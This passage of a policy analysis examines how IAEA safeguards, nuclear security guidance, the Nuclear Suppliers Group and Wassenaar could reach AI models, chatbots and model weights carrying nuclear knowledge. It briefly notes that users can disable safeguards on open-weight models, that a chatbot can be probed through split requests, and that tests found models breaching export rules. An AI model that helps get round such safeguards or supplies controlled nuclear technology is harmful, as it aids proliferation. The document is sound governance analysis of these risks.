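Even a successful update to Annex II would probably do little about AI. The Board may amend "the list of equipment and material", and the duty to report exports uses the same wording. That wording could cover dual-use equipment, since the drafters rejected a title that would have confined Annex II to specially designed items. It is much less likely to cover software or technical knowledge. Adding those would probably require changing the protocol itself, with the consent of each state that has one.

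Annex I is more flexible because it lists activities, and nothing limits these to manufacturing. The Board could in theory add the training of models for centrifuge design. But when the drafters discussed the list, Richard Hooper, then a senior IAEA official, distinguished signs sufficient to show that a state is producing nuclear material from signs that only suggest it. He put beryllium metal, used as a neutron reflector in reactors, in the weaker category, and the drafters left out the facilities that make it. A centrifuge design model would be even weaker evidence, because someone can train one without having any uranium or centrifuges.

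### When AI-assisted research has to be declared

The protocol's rules on research come closest to covering knowledge. States must declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. If the government funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, this duty covers every stage from uranium conversion to reprocessing, wherever the work takes place. For private research, it covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain highly radioactive waste, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about the work. The IAEA suggests that officials send questionnaires to universities and companies and search patent applications.

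The work counts only if it is "specifically related" to developing a process or system, and theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt. The definition does not depend on the tools researchers use. If a government laboratory uses an AI model to design a better rotor, it has to declare the project, as it would if engineers did the calculations by hand. The declaration would give the location and a general description of the work, but would not need to mention the model or include a copy of it.

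A physicist who trains a neural network to predict how neutrons scatter is probably doing basic research. Developing a general chatbot is not specifically related to the fuel cycle, even if the chatbot can answer questions about centrifuges. A private start-up that trains a model to improve reactor designs is a closer case. Private reactor research falls outside the duty, so the state would have to declare the project only if the government had, for example, funded it. If the start-up worked on laser enrichment instead, the state would have to make a reasonable effort to declare the project even if it received no public money.

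The protocol is also vague about where such research takes place when engineers in one country rent servers in another. The more natural reading is that it takes place where the engineers work, since inspectors can question people there and would find little at the data centre. States update these declarations by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so the agency might not learn of an AI-assisted design project that began in January 2026 until May 2027, when the project could already be finished.

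States do not have to report sending research results abroad. As Sevini and colleagues point out, the reporting duties cover the research itself, not collaborations that transfer technology to another country. Researchers at the European Commission have tried to fill part of this gap by searching scientific publications for joint work on Annex I activities. This can reveal published collaborations, but not a private exchange of model weights.

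Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which as nuclear-weapon states could choose which parts of the protocol to accept. Britain had the same choice, and under its protocol it declares state-backed research only if the work is for, in co-operation with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2024). Purely domestic work, with or without AI, does not meet that condition.

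### Weapons work without nuclear material

Much of nuclear weapon design requires no uranium or plutonium. Engineers test conventional explosives and detonators and simulate how the device would behave. AI could plausibly help with the simulations, and the IAEA's authority is most disputed over this kind of work.

On a narrow reading, the agency has no authority to investigate such work if no nuclear material is involved, because comprehensive agreements give safeguards the exclusive purpose of verifying that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Supporters of a broader reading reply that the agency must also check that a state's declarations are complete. Evidence of warhead design is relevant to that check because a state designing a warhead has a motive to hide material.

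In practice the agency has investigated weapons work when it had enough political support. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had pursued a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers, and that some of the modelling had continued until 2009. The agency relied heavily on information from other governments, and Iran had agreed to a timetable for answering its questions. The nuclear deal that Iran and six other countries concluded that year expressly forbade Iran to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers, but Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate to verify this part of the deal. The United States disagreed, and in 2017 the agency's head asked the parties to clarify the matter.

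The Additional Protocol does not resolve the dispute. Its drafters worded the title of Annex II so that the Board could later add equipment for making weapons, according to Sevini and colleagues. But they left out facilities that recover tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of some weapons, after delegations disagreed about including them.

The broader reading seems right where there is a link to nuclear material, since inspectors could hardly check for hidden material while ignoring evidence of a bomb design. The case for it is weaker for a simulation run in an office with no known connection to a nuclear programme. The agency could analyse a tip about the simulation and ask the state to explain it, but would struggle to establish a right to search the computers.

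### What governments and companies volunteer

Because the compulsory reports are narrow, the agency also relies on information it has no right to demand. States and companies can use its Procurement Outreach Programme to tell it about attempts to buy items that may be relevant to nuclear work. For example, a manufacturer might report that a trading company ordered high-strength tubes but could not explain what it wanted them for.

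Refused licences are useful for the same reason. A refusal produces no export and therefore no report under Article 2.a.(ix), but it can show that someone tried to obtain an item and from whom. A buyer turned away by one supplier may well try another, and the agency can connect the attempts only if several governments share what they know. But licensing files contain commercial secrets and sometimes intelligence, which gives governments reason not to share them. *States’ reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* (2015) describes licensing information beyond the Annex II reports as a valuable addition to the agency's analysis, if states are willing to supply it.

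Under its present rules, this channel is probably the IAEA's most realistic way to learn about the misuse of AI. An AI developer that noticed a user repeatedly asking for centrifuge designs could report it to its government or directly to the agency. The protocol does not oblige the developer to do so, and a question to a chatbot is not obviously a "procurement attempt". But analysts could compare such a tip with trade data and the state's declarations, as they already do with information from public sources.

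### Non-compliance and the closed sites in Iran

If the Board finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to correct this. The Statute also requires the Board to report the finding to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can withdraw the agency's assistance and recommend suspending the state's membership rights, but suspension requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference of all member states. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

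The procedure can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off the report that the Statute requires. In June 2026 it adopted another resolution urging Iran to restore full cooperation. That September the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution to make the report, and said that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran further opportunities, as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records. The Security Council was still kept informed during the delay, because the Director General sends reports on Iran to both the Council and the Board, such as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) of 4 June.

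By then inspectors had lost access to the sites that mattered most. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. According to Newsday, it did admit them to almost all the undamaged facilities at least once over the following months. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a new war began on 28 February and that nuclear facilities were again among the targets. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

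Iran's objection has some basis, since inspectors cannot work normally in a country under attack. But the agency maintains that no technical reason now prevents them from returning to the damaged sites, and the four Western governments insist that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran has never ratified its Additional Protocol, but the older and more widely accepted comprehensive agreement already requires most of the access Iran is refusing.

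As a result, the agency has lost track of highly enriched uranium that its inspectors had verified, some of it close to weapons grade. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to it. Inspectors know even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

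## The IAEA's own work on artificial intelligence

IAEA analysts already use AI to sort through satellite images and published information, which remain available when inspectors cannot enter a site. The agency also holds meetings on AI, sponsors research into securing it, and shares information with a company that trains models for the nuclear industry. None of this work restricts exports of AI. The agency's guidance on sensitive information comes closest, because a state that follows it limits what nuclear data a plant or supplier may give to an AI developer.

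### AI in verification

In January 2025 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards invited 30 AI experts to a three-day workshop in Vienna. It summarised the discussions in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (STR-406). The department was already using AI to find and rank open-source information and to review surveillance footage. A camera in a storage hall records long stretches when nothing happens, so software that picks out the few relevant minutes saves inspectors a lot of time. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the agency also uses AI on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities.

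The experts also suggested that models that handle both images and text could detect unexpected movements of nuclear material or search large collections of documents, and that other software could predict when surveillance equipment will fail. For questions about documents, they favoured systems that retrieve relevant passages and answer with references, so that an analyst can check the source. Fine-tuning a language model on the same documents costs more, and staff have to repeat it as the information changes. The experts thought small models would be more reliable and easier to inspect than large general ones for many narrow tasks.

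Workshop participants' main worry about errors was that generative models produce plausible but false answers, which they considered unavoidable at the time. Biased training data can also distort a model's results, and nobody may be able to explain how the model reached them. The participants therefore concluded that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of their reasons are less convincing now, such as the statement that AI does not reason. The conclusion is easier to defend, because a government accused of hiding uranium will want evidence that people can examine and dispute.

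Fabricated data is a different problem because someone produces it to deceive. The workshop report mentions fake images, video, audio and text, and the Oak Ridge authors add manipulated satellite imagery. A state could, for instance, circulate a doctored image that hides a new building or incriminates a rival. The experts recommended detection models, fact-checking tools and staff training. They also wanted the department to experiment with its own artificial data to supplement training sets where real examples are scarce, provided it tests the resulting models under real conditions.

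The workshop participants came close to discussing export control only when they noted that AI may be used in enrichment and reprocessing, and that policymakers and industry would have to work together to prevent misuse. They did not propose any restriction on transfers.

### A symposium, a research project and a data-sharing arrangement

The first International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy took place at the agency's headquarters on 3 and 4 December 2025. The IAEA (2025) had announced its subjects as nuclear power for data centres and AI for the nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects that share to double by 2030. The organisers wanted the results to contribute to a framework for using AI responsibly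 in the nuclear field. Such a framework would cover AI used within the industry rather than what a general chatbot can tell its users about centrifuges, and the symposium did not restrict any transfer.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Trey Lauderdale, head of the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon, signed "Practical Arrangements" that make it easier to transfer IAEA data to the company and give it opportunities to refine its models with that data. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the arrangements cover unclassified information, including publications, and the two sides also plan to distribute AI tools trained on it. Atomic Canyon had already trained a search platform, Neutron, on millions of pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

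Published material would normally fall under the public-domain exemption, so training on it should not require an export licence. But an unpublished data set could contain controlled technology even if it is unclassified, and whether sending it abroad needs a licence would depend on national law.

On 30 April 2025 the agency approved a research project on the computer security of AI systems in nuclear facilities, particularly small modular reactors. The IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025) lists the problems to be studied, including opaque algorithms and attackers who manipulate data while a system is being developed or used. Participants are to develop protective methods, tools for assessing security, and training. The project is also meant to widen member states' access to AI security technology, so if anything it promotes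 transfers. It may still help export control indirectly, since a well-protected model is harder to steal.

### What counts as sensitive nuclear information

The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series advises states on protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. A 2015 guide in the series covers protecting information. Its draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), has reached final approval and editing, according to *NST070*, a page where the German nuclear safety organisation GRS tracks its progress.

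The draft defines sensitive information as information in any form, including software, that could compromise nuclear security if someone disclosed, altered or destroyed it without authority, or blocked its use. Examples include the number of guards on each shift and the positions of intrusion sensors. A general map of a site and the fact that it has guards are not sensitive.

This test differs from the one in export control law, which is whether information is needed to make or use a listed product. Drawings for a winding machine's third axis are controlled technology even though they would not help anyone break into a power plant, while a guard roster, which would help a thief, is not controlled. Some information could meet both tests, such as an advanced reactor design that a company has submitted for licensing.

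The guidance is not binding by itself, but states that have joined the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material have a treaty commitment to protect confidential information. Under the guide, which advises them on how to do this, a state should appoint an authority to oversee information security and decide which organisations to regulate, such as plant operators, government bodies and commercial suppliers. National law should require these organisations to report security incidents and should penalise unauthorised disclosure.

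Those laws do not reach contractors abroad, so the document recommends controlling them through contracts or requiring them to maintain a local presence. States can also agree to protect each other's information. A contractor with access to sensitive information should run its own security management system and allow the customer or the authorities to inspect its premises.

### Nuclear data in prompts and training sets

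The draft's rules are broad enough to apply to AI, although it does not mention the technology. If an engineer at a nuclear plant pastes the site's security plan into a commercial chatbot for a summary, the company that runs the chatbot receives sensitive information. Under the IAEA draft, the plant should first have established that the company needed the plan, signed a non-disclosure agreement and secured a right of inspection. An ordinary subscription is unlikely to include all that. Running a model on the plant's own servers would avoid the outside company, but the plant would still have to prevent colleagues who do not need to see the plan from retrieving it through the model.

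If the engineer instead pastes in controlled drawings and the chatbot runs on servers abroad, the prompt may also be an export. The risk is easy to underestimate. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) cite a McKinsey survey of businesses in general. Executives guessed that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, but the share was about three times higher according to employees themselves. Case Lackner and Zarka suggest that regulators and operators each appoint a data security contact to work closely with export control staff.

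Training a model on nuclear documents raises a further difficulty, because a collection can be more sensitive than any document in it. The draft says authorities should consider this when they classify information. It also relies heavily on labels, which can be attached to a document but not to its traces in a model's weights. The draft calls for sensitive information to be destroyed beyond recovery when it is no longer needed, but a plant cannot reliably delete one document from a trained model. The cautious course would be to protect the whole model at least as strictly as the most sensitive document used to train it.

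Altered data can matter as much as leaked data. The draft warns of attacks intended to mislead "human or machine based decision making". For instance, if a plant trains a model on its inventory records to detect missing nuclear material, an insider could falsify those records so that the model classifies a theft as normal.

Public information is harder to deal with. The drafters accept that classifying it may be impractical, but suggest treating harmless items as sensitive if someone could combine them to reveal a secret. AI models make such combinations much easier. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report on meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers, which the Vienna Center organised with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The experts worried most that a model could combine licensing applications, environmental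 assessments and court records to reveal a plant's weaknesses, and perhaps fill in passages officials had blacked out. They thought this would help an attacker most in choosing a target and planning the attack. Some participants doubted how much the newest models add, since older software can also search large amounts of data quickly.

The archive that Atomic Canyon used for Neutron probably contains many such documents. They were already public, so withholding them from one company would achieve little. Better search also helps regulators and engineers. But the drafters' point about collections is a good reason to review the agency's data as a whole before a company trains on it, even if each item looks harmless.

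The draft also recommends handling all requests for information centrally, because people seeking secrets sometimes send separate requests to different offices of the same organisation. A chatbot that treats each conversation separately is vulnerable to the same trick, and its operator would have to compare questions across conversations to notice it.

### Why the guidance lags behind

In April 2025, Case Lackner, who used to work on nuclear security at the IAEA, and Zarka found "little to no mention" of AI in the Nuclear Security Series. Member states agree on the series by consensus, which takes time and tends to keep the text general. The main recommendations on physical protection date from 2011, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), and are now being revised. The committee responsible for the guidance has also approved a revision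 of the guide on computer security for plant control systems to reflect AI and cloud computing, according to WNTI's *Chairs report IAEA NSGC 27*.

Case Lackner and Zarka argue that the existing treaties already cover AI, because they require states to protect against whatever threats those states identify, and that a treaty naming particular technologies would soon be out of date. Their case for general wording is persuasive for treaties but less so for technical guidance. A plant manager has to decide whether staff may upload a maintenance report to a chatbot, and a general duty of confidentiality does not answer that question. The study proposes informational publications for the short term and possibly a standing working group to give continuing advice.

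Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, few of whom understand both fields. They expect the nuclear sector to do most of the work. Developers can add safeguards to models they run themselves, but a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards of an open-weight model. Nuclear plant operators therefore have to assume that some attackers will have a capable model without restrictions.

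### Forged documents and export licences

One concern in the Vienna Center's supply chain study is that criminals could pose as trusted suppliers and sell counterfeit or sabotaged parts to nuclear facilities. AI can help them forge test results and quality certificates, or invent employees for a company website. In 2024 the security training firm KnowBe4 conducted video interviews and background checks but still hired a North Korean hacker who had used deepfake technology to create a false identity.

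A buyer for a secret weapons programme could use the same methods to invent a respectable research centre and forge documents describing how it will use the goods. The agency's work could be most useful to export control in countering this kind of deception. Specialised AI systems can help detect forgeries. Others can trace links between suppliers, and companies already use them to find cotton produced with forced labour. The agency could train licensing officials to use such tools and circulate examples of forgeries that governments and companies are willing to share. Its own analysts could use the tools to compare suspicious orders with the export reports they already receive.

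Shared security standards could also help. A government that licenses the export of reactor designs could require the recipient to follow the IAEA's security guidance, including when its engineers use AI. The government would have to write this condition into the licence and enforce it, because the IAEA cannot do either.

If an AI company has no nuclear customers, there may be no contract or nuclear regulation that applies the guidance to it. The agency can invite the company to a symposium but cannot require it to filter answers about centrifuges or apply for a licence before publishing model weights. If the agency's analysts discover that a buyer's certificate is forged, they can warn the exporting state, which decides whether to stop the shipment.

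## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and nuclear knowledge in AI systems

The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) come closer than those of any other international body to covering an AI model that has learned how to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. Unlike the IAEA's Annex II, the NSG's lists include technology and software. The lists come with conditions for nuclear trade, which each of the 48 member governments applies when one of its exporters asks for a licence.

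### Two sets of guidelines

For the 2026 conference of NPT members, the group revised the public account of its rules, and the IAEA circulated the new version on 7 May 2026 as INFCIRC/539/Rev.9. The account, titled *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026), describes two sets of guidelines, which the agency publishes as the two parts of another circular, INFCIRC/254.

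Part 1 of the group's guidelines dates from 1978 and governs items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Its annex, the Trigger List, covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and related technology and software. The list is illustrative, so if it doesn't describe an item exactly, officials still have to ask whether the item was designed to produce, process or use material such as plutonium or enriched uranium.

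Before a member approves a Part 1 export, the receiving government must give formal assurances, including that it will not use the item for a nuclear explosive, will protect it physically, and will not pass on the most sensitive items without the exporter's consent. Since 1992 members have required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities before receiving significant new exports. In 1994 they added a "Non-Proliferation Principle", under which the exporting government must itself be satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer's country belongs to the NPT. Under the 2011 text of the guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), suppliers should also exercise "a policy of restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities, equipment and technology for enrichment and reprocessing.

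The group added Part 2 of its guidelines in 1992, after it emerged that an NPT member, evidently Iraq, had bought industrial goods the guidelines did not cover and used them to build Trigger List items. Part 2 covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. Unlike the Trigger List, the Dual-Use List is definitive. Members word its entries narrowly to cover only "significant" and "controllable" items.

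It would be hard for a general-purpose language model to meet that standard. It might be significant if it gave a weapons programme substantial help. "Controllable" presumably means that members can describe the item precisely and that most of its suppliers need licences from them. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to state but is a poor guide to what information about centrifuges the model can provide, and anyone can copy an open-weight model without asking a supplier. An entry for software specially designed to simulate one listed machine would be much easier to defend.

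### Why the Zangger Committee cannot list a model

The Zangger Committee only interprets Article III.2 of the NPT. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* (Tropepi, 2026) reminded the NPT conference that the article does not cover technology, such as reactor design information, or dual-use goods. The committee would therefore exceed its mandate if it listed model weights. Its Trigger List is otherwise close to the NSG's, and the two bodies cooperate in revising their lists. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) notes that most of the technical work on the lists has moved to the NSG.

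Controls on nuclear knowledge therefore have a weaker legal basis than controls on equipment. The committee's list interprets a treaty obligation, whereas the NSG's rules on technology are a political commitment. The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from seeking help in making them, so a government that asked a chatbot for such help would arguably be in breach, but this prohibition does not require the chatbot's developer to refuse.

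### From a proposal to national law

A member that wanted a new entry for models trained to design enrichment equipment could raise the idea in the Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenaries and handles questions about the guidelines and lists. The Consultative Group can refer technical questions to the Technical Experts Group, which members created in 2013. The experts may consider whether an entry's thresholds are out of date, or whether the lists properly account for new and emerging technologies. They send their recommendation back to the Consultative Group, which reports to the plenary, where all 48 governments have to agree. The chair then asks the IAEA to publish the change, and governments write it into their own control lists.

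The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the official record, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Member governments would presumably also have to provide the AI specialists. The group has managed large reviews this way before, including a review of both its control lists that began in 2010 and produced 54 agreed amendments by 2013.

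The Nuclear Suppliers Group held its 2025 plenary in Cape Town from 21 to 25 July and announced the updated list, including the turboexpander amendment, on its website that month. The IAEA published the list nine months later, in April 2026, as part of INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2. This was fairly quick because 2025 was the last year of a three-year publication cycle, whereas changes agreed in 2023 had waited nearly three years. If the group keeps to this cycle, a government that relies on the IAEA's version might not act on a change agreed in 2026 until 2029.

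Leading AI developers release new models every few months. The two Anthropic models that the US Commerce Department restricted in June 2026 were not yet on the market when delegates met in Cape Town. An entry based on a model's size or test scores could be obsolete before most governments had adopted it. This delay in adoption matters less for the existing entries on technology. If the weights of a new model contain secret centrifuge designs, they can fall under the same entry as the blueprints without an amendment to the list.

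The need for consensus is probably a bigger obstacle than the schedule, since Russia and China are both members. Maletta and colleagues describe China as the member most closely aligned with developing states' criticism of nuclear export controls, and China has warned that using controls as a geopolitical tool undermines peaceful cooperation. If China saw a proposal on AI models as an extension of the American chip controls, it would have good reason to block it. A narrow entry for enrichment software might have a better chance, since China also has an interest in preventing more states from building nuclear weapons.

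### Refused licences and unlisted items

Members can also act against a suspicious buyer without changing a list. When a government refuses to license a dual-use item, it sends the other members a denial notice. Those members have agreed not to approve a transfer of such an item without first consulting the government that refused.

For example, a company might apply to export a model fine-tuned on confidential records of a listed machine to a foreign research institute. The company's government refuses because it doubts the institute's stated purpose for the model. The institute then turns to a supplier in another member state. Officials there should find the notice of the refusal and ask the first government for its reasons before approving a sale. They may still approve it, because the group takes no collective decisions on licences, but they will know as much of what the first government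 knew as it is willing to share.

The procedure depends on someone applying for a licence. If a chatbot declines to answer a question, or its developer closes a suspicious account, no government has refused a licence, so no notice goes out. Officials might also find it hard to decide whether another company's model is the same sort of item. Two models with entirely different weights can give the same instructions, so comparing the technology and the buyer would be more useful than comparing the files.

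Refusals are rare. According to the group's own account in the IAEA circular, members have refused listed items to only a few NPT parties, and almost all their refusals have involved states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

At their 2004 plenary in Göteborg, members added to the guidelines a catch-all provision covering items that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A government could apply its own version of this provision to a general chatbot, for instance if the developer learned during contract negotiations that the customer was a front for a weapons laboratory. Developers seldom know this much about the people who use a public chatbot. Those that review suspicious conversations know more and may learn something that obliges them to apply for a licence, so a badly drafted catch-all rule could discourage such reviews.

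### Which rules could reach an AI model

The table applies these rules to five kinds of transfer. The answers are interpretations, because the guidelines leave each government to decide how its own law classifies a model.

| Transfer | NSG lists | Denial notice | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on confidential enrichment or reprocessing designs | Probably covered as Part 1 technology | Doubtful, as members agreed the procedure for dual-use items | Not needed |
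| Weights trained on confidential data about a listed dual-use machine | Probably covered by Part 2 | Yes, if a government refuses a licence | Not needed |
| Access to a general chatbot | Probably not covered | Only if a government requires a licence and refuses it | Possible if the developer knows of a link to a weapons programme |
| A chatbot's answer containing listed technology | Arguably covered | Unlikely, as nobody applies for a licence before asking | Not needed if the lists apply |
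| Open weights of a general model | Usually not covered | No | Impractical, as the developer does not know who downloads them |

Part 1's conditions are poorly suited to AI models, even when it covers them. A receiving government can promise not to pass the weights on, but it may never find out that an engineer has copied them. Requiring safeguards in the receiving country does little to control the model, because inspectors mainly track nuclear material.

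The group's treatment of India, which has never joined the NPT, has the same difficulty. Since 2008 the group has allowed its members to supply India with listed items and technology for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. An official can visit such a facility and check whether an imported pump is still there, but an AI model imported to plan maintenance at a reprocessing plant could be running both there and at a military site.

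Governments also divide licensing differently. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Department of Energy regulates transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under rules known as Part 810. The Commission handles nuclear equipment and material, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items. An American company that wanted to send a foreign partner a model trained on enrichment designs would therefore probably deal with the Department of Energy rather than the bureau that licenses AI chips. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit licenses both nuclear equipment and know-how. According to its guidance, *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, it assesses Trigger List applications with a specialist non-proliferation unit in the energy ministry.

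### Guidance on intangible transfers

The supplier regimes were dealing with knowledge sent electronically before AI became a concern. According to SIPRI, the NSG and the other three main regimes already required controls on intangible transfers in 2017, and European governments were by then discussing how to apply those controls to cloud computing.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) completed a review of their good-practice document on the subject at the Cape Town plenary in July 2025. The group's *Good Practices* page describes the document as an overview of practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology, but does not mention AI or cloud access. The chair's statement from the plenary, released by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025), does not mention AI or intangible transfers.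 The NSG home page lists the July 2025 changes in its news but no statement from a 2026 plenary.

National guidance is more specific, but it differs between countries. The UK government's *Export of technology* (2021) treats access to controlled technology by someone overseas as a transfer. The American opinions on cloud software, mentioned earlier, are narrower. If an enrichment company let engineers at a foreign subsidiary question a model kept on its own server, in Britain it would have to consider what the engineers could access, whereas under the American opinions more would depend on what the model's answers contained.

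The NSG could reduce this confusion by agreeing on when a query to a hosted model counts as a transfer and what records the company should keep. This would not require any additions to the lists. Members would still need consensus to endorse the advice, but governments may find it easier to accept non-binding good practices.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

NPT members last had a chance to give the group political direction at their Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. It was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said that members disagreed on more than one issue, but the most prominent dispute concerned Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear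 weapons, and Iran would not accept it.

The conference therefore adopted nothing new on export controls. Action 36 of 2010 is still the last text on the subject that a review conference agreed. It encourages states to draw on multilaterally negotiated guidelines when they develop their own controls, and Tropepi cited it in support of the NSG. The ambassador's update on the group's work since 2022 did not mention AI. It reported that members had finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices in 2024 and had concluded that the arrangements they examined needed no changes.

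Delegates discussed AI mostly in connection with the existing arsenals of nuclear-armed states. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the final draft dropped this wording but kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews (2026) reports that language on AI in nuclear command and control was also removed, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. Neither of the deleted passages addressed whether AI helps more states acquire nuclear weapons.

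NSG members can continue their work without a conference document, but a review conference has helped revive the group before. The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and its members created the dual-use guidelines partly in response to recommendations from a committee of the 1990 conference. The next conference is not due until 2031.

### Does AI make nuclear weapons easier to build?

The case for extending nuclear controls to AI models depends partly on how much the models would help a weapons programme, and the evidence on this is indirect. The Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four American developers, described earlier, are good evidence that models can breach export rules, but they covered defence articles generally and do not show that anyone has come closer to a nuclear weapon.

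The Vienna Center held meetings of nuclear security experts and AI developers, and the results appeared in 2025. The meetings produced informed opinions but no measurements, and the main concern was attacks on nuclear facilities. A better study would give comparable teams realistic engineering problems and let only some of them use an AI model. Its organisers would have trouble publishing the details, because the answers that best demonstrated a danger would probably be classified.

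Sceptics argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and a chatbot cannot supply either. Producing them takes industrial plant, specialised equipment and a lot of time, which gives suppliers or inspectors several chances to notice. The Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967 also offers some evidence that weapon design is not what holds programmes back. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and judged the result credible. AI may therefore be lowering a barrier that was already fairly low for trained physicists.

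This argument is strong for a small group that starts with nothing, but less convincing for a state with engineers, money and some industry, because producing the material depends partly on knowledge. Iraq's programme used uncontrolled goods to make controlled ones, and good engineering advice would help anyone attempting the same. Much of the relevant skill comes from practice, and engineers may never write it down. A model trained on public text would lack most of this experience, but one fine-tuned on an enrichment company's fault reports might contain some of it. Governments therefore have good reason to treat the company's model more strictly than a general chatbot, and Part 1 already gives them a basis for doing so.

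The argument from scarce material also assumes that the state does not already have the material. Iran had highly enriched uranium when inspectors lost track of it in 2025. A state in that position would need much less help with enrichment and would have more use for help with the remaining design and engineering.

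## The Wassenaar Arrangement and controls on AI chips

The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has an entry for fast computers that measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but much less for AI. Some governments have considered an entry that would suit AI chips better. Every member, including Russia, would have to agree to add it to the list.

### A successor with weaker powers

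Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which 17 mostly Western states restricted sales of high technology to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The new arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and it has no declared target. Its founders included Russia, one of the countries COCOM had targeted.

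When members list an item, they agree to require a licence for it, but they cannot stop another member from granting one. In 2018, for example, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence. The US government could not veto the sale, so it campaigned to persuade the Netherlands to refuse the licence, as Reuters reported in 2020.

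An entry for AI chips would likewise require Japan or Germany to examine each sale but leave them free to approve it.

### How an entry gets onto the list

Proposals for the list go to the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chaired in 2026. The group makes recommendations to the plenary, where representatives of all members meet once a year, usually in December. A separate working group handles policy, and licensing and enforcement officials have their own annual meeting. Every decision requires consensus, and members keep their deliberations strictly confidential, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The arrangement therefore publishes what its members agreed, but not which proposals they rejected or which members objected.

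Each government then changes its law at its own pace. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four of the technologies agreed by the plenary in December 2021 to American law in August 2022, and made the remaining changes in February 2023. At that pace, the United States might not finish adopting changes agreed in December 2027 until early 2029. BIS can move much faster alone. It introduced its own entry for AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

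### What members tell each other

Members report their deliveries of major conventional arms to non-members every six months. The arrangement's founding document, the Initial Elements, also calls for members to report licences they have refused for dual-use goods. They report approved exports only for items on a shorter Sensitive List. An archived US guide, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes a US commitment to share as much information as possible about shipments of these items to non-members.

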